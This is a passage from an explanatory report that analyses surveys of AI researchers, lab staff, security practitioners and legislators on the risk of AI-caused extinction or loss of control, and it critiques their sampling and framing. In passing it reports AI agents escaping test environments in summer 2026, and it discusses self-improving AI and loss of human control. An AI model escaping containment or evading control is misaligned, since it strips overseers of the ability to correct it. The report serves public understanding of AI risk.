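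Fifteen percent is an ordinary response rate for a large survey of experts, but the 85 percent who did not answer may think differently. The team checked for signs of this and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, according to the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025. This suggests that respondents were similar to non-respondents in characteristics the team could observe, such as where they had published. It is less informative about their opinions on AI risk, which the team could not look up for people who never replied.

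### The 2024 survey

The figures were two years old by the time the journal version came out, and AI Impacts had already run the survey again using much the same method. It collected the answers in December 2024 and released them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a rate of 10 percent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

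The table shows how the answers have changed. The median and mean are respondents' estimates of the chance that future AI advances will ever cause extinction or similar disempowerment. The last column gives the year by which respondents, taken together, gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Respondents | Median | Mean | Even chance of machines outperforming people at every task |
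|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 15.7% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 16.2% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 18.3% | 2042 |

Only some respondents answered the question about extinction, and in 2022 there were just 149 of them.

The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median often jumps straight from 5 to 10 percent. This happens when more than half of respondents answer 10 percent or more. In 2023, over 40 percent already gave such an answer on each of the three questions that directly mentioned extinction or disempowerment. In 2024, 51 percent did across the three questions combined. The mean, which does not jump this way, rose by only about two percentage points. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, and their expected date for very capable AI had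 moved five years closer.

Portfolio also reports that 26 percent of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 25 percent or higher. Respondents disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When AI Impacts asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. The share who wanted progress to be much slower had risen from 5 to 9 percent.

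The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, as AI Impacts acknowledges. It finds people through their publications, and these companies now publish less at the venues it uses. This gap matters more each year. All the answers predate the AI breakouts of summer 2026.

Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI but have no known skill at forecasting. One of the respondents' predictions already looks too slow. In 2023, they thought AI was 27 years away from an even chance of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. Less than three years later, AI was helping to answer problems that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A mistake about timing doesn't show that respondents underestimated the risk. But those who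 expected several decades to prepare, and now expect several years, may well want to revise a risk estimate that depended on having that time.

### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, between the two AI Impacts surveys, a team at University College London asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team emailed 99,516 randomly selected researchers who had published AI papers and offered no reward. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyzes 4,260 complete responses and reports a response rate of 7.6 percent. The survey covered a broader group than those by AI Impacts, including scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. Respondents worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, and 77 percent worked in universities or research organizations.

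The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent. The most common category was malicious use (10.6 percent), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent).

The 3 percent for existential risk excludes related answers that were put in other categories. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0 percent, superintelligent or sentient systems for 2.0 percent, and disempowerment for 1.0 percent. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 10.4 percent, and less if some answers fell into two of the categories. Even on this broader count, about nine in ten researchers named something other than AI escaping human control. An answer about terrorists using AI to make a virus would presumably have counted under malicious use.

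This is compatible with a median risk estimate of 5 percent because the two figures measure different things. The 5 percent is the probability of extinction from AI that a typical researcher gave, while the 3 percent is the share of researchers who named extinction as their top worry. If 100 researchers all saw a 5 percent chance of extinction and were all nearly certain that AI would flood the next election with fake videos, but each could name only one worry, all 100 might choose the videos. No one would then have named extinction, though the median estimate of its probability would still be 5 percent.

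AI Impacts' data show the same pattern. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 83 percent of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while only 46 percent said so about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Largely the same respondents gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

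The answers are consistent but a little strange. Taken literally, a 5 percent chance that everyone dies amounts to 400 million expected deaths, many more than fake videos are likely to cause. A researcher who multiplied probability by harm would find it hard to rank misinformation higher. Perhaps most people don't decide what to worry about that way, and are more troubled by harm they can already see or do something about. Or perhaps some respondents wrote "5 percent" to mean that the possibility isn't absurd, and would not defend the figure if pressed. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations.

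O'Donovan and colleagues favor something like the second. They argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary for the British research program Responsible AI UK, the team writes that the answers are valuable for what they reveal about risk perceptions, not as predictions.

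That is a fair description of their survey, but it limits what they can conclude. They write that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. Yet 51 percent of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24 percent disagreed. Those who considered it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent, against 1 percent of those who did not). An open question about researchers' greatest worry gives good evidence of what they would like people to pay attention to, but almost none of how likely they think extinction is.

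Most researchers in both surveys were optimistic overall. In the University College London survey, 87 percent thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks are greater.

### Smaller surveys since the end of 2025

There is much less evidence about what researchers have thought since AI agents began escaping from test environments. On November 7, 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported that more than half of the 103 researchers surveyed by Cybernews, an online publication, wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The survey ran from October 1 to 9. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the respondents had written or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including some that had not been peer-reviewed.

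More than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Catastrophe is a broader category than extinction or permanent disempowerment. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 9.7 percent expected it to be extremely bad. Asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9 percent chose malicious use, 28.2 percent chose structural effects such as concentrated power and economic upheaval, and fewer chose misalignment. Just under 40 percent wanted development to slow down, another 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter preferred the current pace.

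With 103 respondents, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of almost ten percentage points either way. Within that margin, the risk estimates look no higher than in December 2024, when 51 percent of the AI Impacts sample gave at least a 10 percent chance to a more severe outcome. Support for slowing down differs more between the surveys. In 2024, 34 percent favored slower progress, and in October 2026 about 55 percent wanted to slow down or pause. The questions differed, and Cybernews asked its own a few weeks after several prominent researchers had called for a slowdown, but sampling error alone can't explain so large a gap. If opinion did shift, researchers may have changed their minds more about how well companies are handling the risk than about how large it is.

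Some researchers refuse to give a number. In November 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. When a survey asks for a percentage, people with this view either skip the question or give a figure they don't believe in.

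Experts are more willing to predict disasters that fall far short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 international AI experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. With practical safeguards in place, they judged that five would still exceed 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power.

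"Catastrophic" here means an outcome such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so these figures are less alarming than they look beside those of AI Impacts. Hurricane Katrina would have met the financial threshold. An expert could therefore expect AI to cause several catastrophes by 2030 and still consider human extinction practically impossible.

### AI that improves AI

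*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on why they disagree about existential risk. Field, Douglas and Krueger later interviewed 25 leading researchers about the automation of AI research, and 20 of them ranked it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Twenty out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole field. The interviewers wanted a range of views and chose people who either worked at leading AI companies or had published on recursive improvement at a top venue. Researchers who study recursive improvement are more likely to think it matters than those who work on, say, computer vision. The interviews are better evidence of how experts reason about the issue than of how many hold each opinion.

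Opinion in the wider community about explosive technological progress changed little from 2016 to 2023. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent thought the argument was about equally likely to be broadly right or wrong. AI Impacts also asked how likely such progress was within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and the median answer was 20 percent each time.

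By October 2026, a quarter of the researchers in the Cybernews survey believed that AI could already improve itself with little human help. Playtech reports that 30.4 percent found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33.3 percent found this somewhat plausible, and 7.8 percent found it not at all plausible. However, someone who sees a 2 percent chance of this could reasonably call it plausible.

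Researchers who expect progress to stall have less reason to worry about an existential threat from AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4 percent said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, though 22.3 percent said AGI already exists. This disagreement about the present may help explain why researchers' predictions for the rest of the century vary so widely.

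### AI safety specialists

People who work on AI risk full time are much more pessimistic. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34.1 percent.

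The closest comparison is AI Impacts' question about the next 100 years, which had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent in 2023. Both questions ask about nearly the same outcome. The summit's deadline is about 25 years earlier, which should have made its figures lower, so it cannot explain why they are higher. The more than two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but the typical researcher in the December 2024 survey still said 10 percent, with no deadline.

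The summit's attendees also expect powerful AI sooner. Their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033, compared with 2042 in the AI Impacts sample. It is hard to say how much earlier their forecast is, because they used a lower bar. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, while the AI Impacts sample was asked about AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

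The organizers invited leading figures in a community that formed around the belief that AI could be extremely dangerous, so the 25 percent shouldn't be presented as the opinion of AI researchers, or even of all AI safety specialists. People who had decided that the risk was negligible had little reason to attend. But these 59 people have probably spent more time on the question than almost anyone in the larger surveys. Their estimates could be higher because they know the arguments better, because the arguments attracted people already inclined to believe them, or both.

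### What laboratory staff say

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing to build systems they could not fully control. According to the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Several of his colleagues confirmed that this was their own view.

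The best-known reply came from Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that this was his personal view, not a company estimate. Hubinger also wrote that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and that the risk from present models was low. His warning concerned future systems that he thinks could arrive within ten years.

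Others were less specific. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In 2023, Christiano had given separate percentages for extinction and for other ways of ruining the future. "Meaningful risk" sounds more urgent than those figures, but it doesn't show whether his estimate has risen.

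*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several numerical estimates and notes how much their assumptions differ. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70 percent within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Hubinger estimated at least 10 percent over a decade, and Geoffrey Irving estimated 50 percent but gave no date. If the risk were the same every year, Williams's estimate would be about 33 percent a year and Hubinger's minimum about 1 percent. Although both men are very worried, their estimates could therefore differ by a factor of about thirty.

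Irving gave his figure in a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behavior. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another participant, gave a figure of at least 10 percent, which he called absurdly high. Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by the time SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the series. Palisade says this group is unrepresentative because it found people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and safety teams were overrepresented.

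Staff at these companies have obvious reasons to exaggerate the danger, since it makes their products sound powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind raised this in her interview and encouraged viewers to be suspicious, because a laboratory pays her salary. But this explanation does not fit people like Coxon and Turner, who had left, or employees who argue that their own companies should slow down, though sincere estimates could still be wrong.

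Some people with similar experience reject such estimates altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Hubinger's estimate is hard to disprove, since humanity's survival would not refute it. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, objected to a particular scenario involving a virus. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he said that having the parts is not enough to make a virus, because the sequence, the temperature and the order of the steps all have to be right. If it were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too.

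The number of worried employees is more informative than the estimates a few have given. More than 1,000 staff at AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published in summer 2026. In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. So the concern extends well beyond a few people on safety teams. But an employee can think a model is unsafe to release because it would help criminals break into banks, while seeing almost no chance that it would end humanity.

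None of this shows what share of laboratory staff agree with Hubinger, and the AI Impacts surveys include too few of them to provide an estimate. An anonymous poll of all technical staff at one of these companies, on the likelihood of a specific outcome by a specific date, would be a much better test of Coxon's claim.

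## How likely do policymakers and policy professionals think it is?

Few surveys have asked people in government how likely AI is to end humanity or escape human control. The most informative one covers 111 American national security practitioners. The median respondent gave a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but most put the chance of AI driving humanity extinct within 50 years below 1 percent. Published results from surveys of local officials, foreign policy experts and legislators cover views on regulation, war or jobs, but include no estimate of extinction risk.

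### Who answered the national security survey

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Its response rate was about a third, compared with 15 percent for AI Impacts in 2023, but the comparison favors IST because it recruited largely through its own contacts. IST's survey had more than 70 questions, took 30 to 50 minutes and paid $150. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt some pressure to sound reasonable.

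The sample's strength is its respondents' experience. Among the 87 percent who had worked for the US government, the median length of service was ten years, and nearly a quarter had served for 20 or more. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 47 percent of those with government experience had worked in the Department of Defense, 36 percent in the State Department, 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President and 17 percent in or for Congress. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals. At the report's launch, co-author Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said her institute had previously found such people very difficult to reach (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

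Eighty-five percent of the respondents said that their job involved identifying or analyzing AI's risks and opportunities, or developing strategies for them, and all the respondents were based in the United States. The results may therefore not hold for officials who rarely deal with AI or for those in other countries.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, funded the survey. In October 2025 it had published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely. IST says its authors alone are responsible for the analysis. A funder's strong opinion may affect which questions a survey includes and who agrees to answer them, though it doesn't make the answers wrong.

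The survey opened shortly after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results. That seems likely for the question about control. It is less obvious for the question about extinction, because the agents' escape did not show that they could kill everyone.

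### Control, catastrophe and extinction

IST asked about three outcomes, each with its own deadline.

| Outcome | Deadline | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median 33%; middle half of respondents 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave at least 10%; 40% gave at least 5% |
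| AI drives humanity extinct | Within 50 years | A majority gave less than 1% |

The press release misreports the first result by stating that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years. The 33 percent was the median probability that respondents gave. The share who thought it more likely than not must be between a quarter and a half, because the median was below 50 percent and a quarter of respondents answered 75 percent or more. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili described respondents as very confident that AI would operate outside human control within a decade, but the median respondent thought it less likely than not.

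A more serious uncertainty is what respondents thought they were estimating. The report describes the outcome as AI operating "outside human control", while the press release adds that there would be no way to regain it. The escapes of summer 2026 might already fit the report's looser description. If respondents had the stricter one in mind, the median respondent gave a one-in-three chance to something close to permanent disempowerment by 2036, which would be a more alarming estimate than the typical AI researcher gave for any existential outcome. The answers clustered at both ends of the scale, perhaps partly because respondents had different events in mind.

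Whichever they had in mind, most did not expect it to lead to mass death. A respondent who gave 33 percent for loss of control and 3 percent for the catastrophe would expect at most about one loss of control in eleven to kill more than 10 million people. The actual figure would be lower, because the 3 percent also covers other ways AI could cause the catastrophe, such as by helping a terrorist.

When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents to rank AI's threats to US national security, 72 percent put adversaries' misuse of AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, in their top three, more than any other threat. Automated disinformation came second with 51 percent. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems tied for third with security flaws in those systems, at 39 percent each. So a large minority of security practitioners took seriously something like the gradual disempowerment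 that Kulveit and colleagues describe, although IST did not ask how likely it was to become permanent.

Respondents with relevant expertise could answer further questions about their own field. Of the 25 who answered those on chemical and biological weapons, 33 percent thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk that someone would develop a biological weapon, and another 37 percent expected it to within two or three years. In a group this small, changing one answer moves a result by four percentage points. In the cybersecurity section, which had 42 respondents, nobody was highly confident that operators could regain control of a cyber AI system that had exceeded its limits. Nearly half said this depended entirely on how the system was built and deployed.

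Most respondents expect extremely capable AI within a decade or so and still consider extinction very unlikely, so their low estimates don't come from doubts about AI progress. The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032, and was 90 percent confident that it would arrive by 2040. The median date for AI that significantly surpasses humans in every domain was 2038, although 20 respondents thought it would never come. A few respondents rejected AGI and superintelligence as useful concepts for policy. Thirty-nine percent of all respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, and the same share were sceptical. The survey doesn't show whether respondents had considered scenarios in which people die out slowly, or were thinking only of something like a war or a pandemic.

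Some respondents also had trouble expressing uncertainty in numbers. For each forecast of a date, IST asked for an early, a central and a late estimate. Seventeen of the 111 gave dates that were out of order, such as an "early" date after the central one, and another two had apparently swapped the early and late dates. IST found no invalid answers to the questions about probabilities, but the errors in dates are still a reason not to read much into the difference between a 2 percent and a 4 percent chance of catastrophe from the same people.

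### How much risk would they accept?

IST took inspiration for its project from Arthur Compton, the physicist who had to decide in 1942 what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be too high to go ahead with the atomic bomb. In the report's foreword, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan say they wanted a similar figure for AI. The survey therefore asked respondents what chance of catastrophe society should tolerate to gain the economic and strategic advantages of leading in AI.

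Thirty-five percent set the limit below 1 percent, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name one. Another 26 percent would accept a risk of 5 percent or more, including a startling 12 percent who would accept a 20 percent or greater chance of a catastrophe on this scale. Some of that 12 percent may have thought that falling behind China would be about as dangerous, but IST did not ask them to explain.

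The report then compares each person's limit with that person's own estimate of the chance of a catastrophe before 2050. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions:

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | Share of the 56 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range than the limit | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

Adding the first two rows gives 61 percent, the figure that IST presents most prominently. Its press release doesn't mention that the figure is based on 56 people, and the foreword attributes the result to "a majority of respondents". The 61 percent are 34 people, or 31 percent of the full sample. If the other 55 had all answered, the share could have been anywhere from 31 percent, if all of them had put the risk below their limit, to 80 percent, if none had.

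The 61 percent also depends on how the report treats ties. Respondents chose ranges, such as 1 percent to just under 5 percent. Someone who had in mind a risk of 2 percent and a limit of 4 percent would choose the same range for both and be counted as "at or above" the limit. Without the ties, the share falls to 45 percent, yet a chart heading in the report's appendix says that most experts place the risk *above* their own limit.

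The figure could not establish that a majority held this view, because even a random sample of 56 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. This sample was not random, and those who answered both questions selected themselves a second time by being willing to give numbers. The comparison therefore excludes people who say that nobody can put a figure on the risk.

A respondent's estimate of the risk doesn't have to be high to exceed their own limit. Someone who will accept no more than half a percent is over the limit with an estimate of 1 percent. The result therefore reflects people's low tolerance for risk as much as their estimates of it.

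The comparison supports a more modest claim, that about 25 people with serious experience in national security believe the chance of AI killing more than 10 million people is higher than their country should accept. Several of them may influence what happens next. But we can't estimate from their answers what share of the security establishment agrees with them.

A couple of dozen respondents probably named a limit but did not estimate the risk of catastrophe. About three-quarters of respondents named a limit, which would be more than 80 people if everyone answered that question, but only 56 gave concrete answers to both questions. The report includes undecided respondents when it calculates percentages for the question about limits. If it did the same for the catastrophe question, somewhat more than 26 percent of the actual estimates would be 10 percent or higher.

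Respondents' policy preferences were more moderate than one would expect from the 61 percent figure. On the trade-off between developing AI quickly and developing it safely, 38 percent chose a balanced approach, 32 percent favored safety and 29 percent favored speed. Only 12 percent wanted to strongly prioritize safety. Someone who believes the risk is unacceptable could still choose "balanced" because they think slowing down in one country would not reduce it much. Respondents agreed more about AI autonomy. Only 10 percent wanted the United States to prioritize AI systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, and 96 percent said that any decision to use nuclear weapons must remain with humans.

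### Local officials

The survey with the best sampling had no question about extinction. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys officials for academic research, drew random samples of officials serving counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. ChatGPT came out between the two waves, so the results show how opinion changed as AI became major news.

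The question closest to existential risk was whether AI would have a positive or negative overall effect on the United States between now and 2100. In 2022, 37 percent expected a positive effect and 35 percent a negative one. A year later, 22 percent expected a positive effect and 55 percent a negative one. Random variation between samples of this size can't explain the shift.

These answers still can't be turned into a probability of catastrophe, because an official who expects AI to wipe out humanity would choose "very negative", but so might one who expects mass unemployment and endless fake news. Answers to the other questions suggest that the more ordinary fears were widespread. Across both waves, 83 percent of officials expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69 percent expected more misinformation and 53 percent expected it to weaken American democracy. War between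 great powers was the closest item on the list to a global catastrophe. Fifty-six percent thought AI would make such a war more likely, but 24 percent said they didn't know, one of the highest such rates in the survey.

The researchers also tested whether reminding people how long the period was would change their answers. They told a randomly chosen group that some children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100, then asked about AI's overall effect. The reminder made no statistically significant difference.

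Local officials are at the edge of the policy elite on AI. More than half thought their government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half did not feel well enough informed to make them. Even so, the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 percent to 74 percent in a year, with the largest increase among Republicans, from 43 to 68 percent. The data are more than three years old and predate almost everything security practitioners had in mind when they answered IST's questions.

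### Foreign policy experts

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank and membership organization, ran a survey from April 30 to June 16, 2026, almost the same weeks as IST's. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. CFR sent the survey to its own members and to members of a global network of foreign policy institutes, but 84 percent of those who gave their location were in North America.

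"Foreign policy experts" is a fairly loose description of this group. Among those who named their sector, 12 percent worked for a national government and 4 percent for an international organization, while 43 percent were in the private sector, including 10 percent at AI laboratories or infrastructure companies. Forty-one percent were 65 or older. Most respondents between 35 and 49 expected that only a few actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, but only 32 percent of those 65 and older did.

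CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asks whether military use of AI makes conflict between great powers more or less likely by 2035. It also asks respondents to rank the sources of such escalation, including autonomous weapons acting without adequate human control. CFR's references to loss of control are therefore about weapons in a crisis between states. The questionnaire does not ask about extinction, mass death or a general loss of control. Respondents thought these risks made great power conflict more likely, which is relevant to global catastrophe but doesn't show how many people they thought would die.

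The survey is more useful on whether governments could respond to a growing danger. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that more than 80 percent of respondents expected international AI governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than coherent. Only 5 percent expected domestic institutions to keep pace with the technology, and three-quarters expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states. If the respondents are right, correcting course after an early failure will become harder, and Carlsmith's argument depends heavily on whether people can do that.

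But more than 70 percent of respondents said that a serious AI accident would push governance toward greater coherence. Carlsmith similarly expects smaller accidents to provoke a response. The respondents answered before the summer's escapes, which may test their prediction. None of these answers is an estimate of existential risk, because a person can expect governance to fail badly and still believe that AI will never be capable of ending humanity.

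### Legislators and their staff

Surveys of national and state legislators are either old or about other subjects. In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 US state legislators, and 129 offices took part, a response rate of about 2 percent. Their article *How New Issues Become Polarized* describes questions on whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks and on how to weigh ethics against innovation. The respondents were fairly similar to state legislators as a whole, though Republicans were slightly overrepresented. But with so few offices responding, their opinions may still not have been typical, and they answered about a year before ChatGPT was released.

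In May 2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 108 British members of Parliament for Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44 percent felt optimistic about AI and 23 percent felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports that only 6 percent thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* adds that 67 percent were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content.

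YouGov finished its survey on May 31, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction and before Rishi Sunak's government hosted its AI safety summit that November. The results therefore show how prepared MPs felt just before extinction became a regular subject in Westminster, but show almost nothing about how dangerous they thought AI could become.

More recent American polls have reached many more policymakers but covered other topics. Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and government agencies. Of these, 27 percent said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025 (Hawkins, *AI use surges among policymakers*, 2026). In another poll, 57 percent of congressional aides wanted a combination of federal and state regulation (Institute for Family Studies, *New Survey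 Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid*, 2026). These polls show at least that it is possible to survey policymakers in large numbers. Penta's sample was more than eighteen times the size of IST's, and we would have learned more about US officials' opinions on extinction from one extra question in it, with a clear outcome and deadline, than from all the surveys above.

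In a smaller study in early 2025, RAND researchers asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy to assess 11 types of legal and policy measures for reducing the probability of catastrophic events. The study took the danger as given, and the experts judged whether the measures were feasible and desirable, not how likely a catastrophe was. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that they had little optimism about most of the measures and became more sceptical over three rounds. None of these surveys covers European Union officials as a group.

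### What politicians say and propose

Without surveys, politicians' speeches and bills offer only indirect evidence of what they believe. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would pause AI development until guardrails exist and ban superintelligence completely, Common Dreams reported. Earlier that year, Sanders had published a Wall Street Journal article with a headline about AI killing jobs, democracy and "maybe the human race" (quoted in Currier, 2026).

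These are signs of salience, meaning how much attention a subject gets. They show that a US senator can now raise extinction from AI in a major newspaper and try to legislate about it, but they don't show how likely Sanders thinks it is. "Maybe" fits a probability of 1 percent as well as 40 percent, and the bill would also appeal to someone worried mainly about jobs.

You can't reliably tell from someone's support for a ban whether their estimate of the risk is high or low. A legislator who puts the risk at 2 percent has good reason to vote for a ban if, like a third of IST's respondents, they think society should accept less than 1 percent. A colleague who puts it at 20 percent might vote against the ban, believing that a Chinese company would build the same system a year later with fewer safeguards. Legislators also have to consider their party, their donors and the next election.

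Many official warnings concern something much less severe than extinction. On September 3, 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI called the summer's incidents a warning shot and wrote that models going rogue could endanger digital infrastructure and the essential systems that keep society running (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Members of the House of Representatives raised various worries at a roundtable on AI and American power. Rep. Yassamin Ansari brought up the use of AI in the war with Iran and its energy consumption, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, an article republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min.

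*What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a LessWrong post, attempts to measure the salience of existential risk from AI across all of Congress. It used one AI model to search for every member's public statements on AI and another to score each member's concern about existential risk. It concludes that awareness of AGI is not widespread and does not follow party lines, and that both parties are preoccupied with China. The search found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

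The author warns that such summaries are subjective and noisy, and that politicians often change their minds. The scores also measure only what members have said in public, which better software would not change. A member who is privately terrified and one who has never thought about the subject would both be missing from the data. A member who scores high on concern has talked about the risk, but may have done so because constituents keep asking about it.

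In Britain, much of the visible concern follows a campaign by ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants to prevent superintelligence. In September 2024, the group began briefing parliamentarians and asking them to support a public statement about the risk of extinction. García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that just over a third of those she had briefed by May 2025 were MPs. The rest came from the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. According to *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the campaign by February 2026, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defense secretary.

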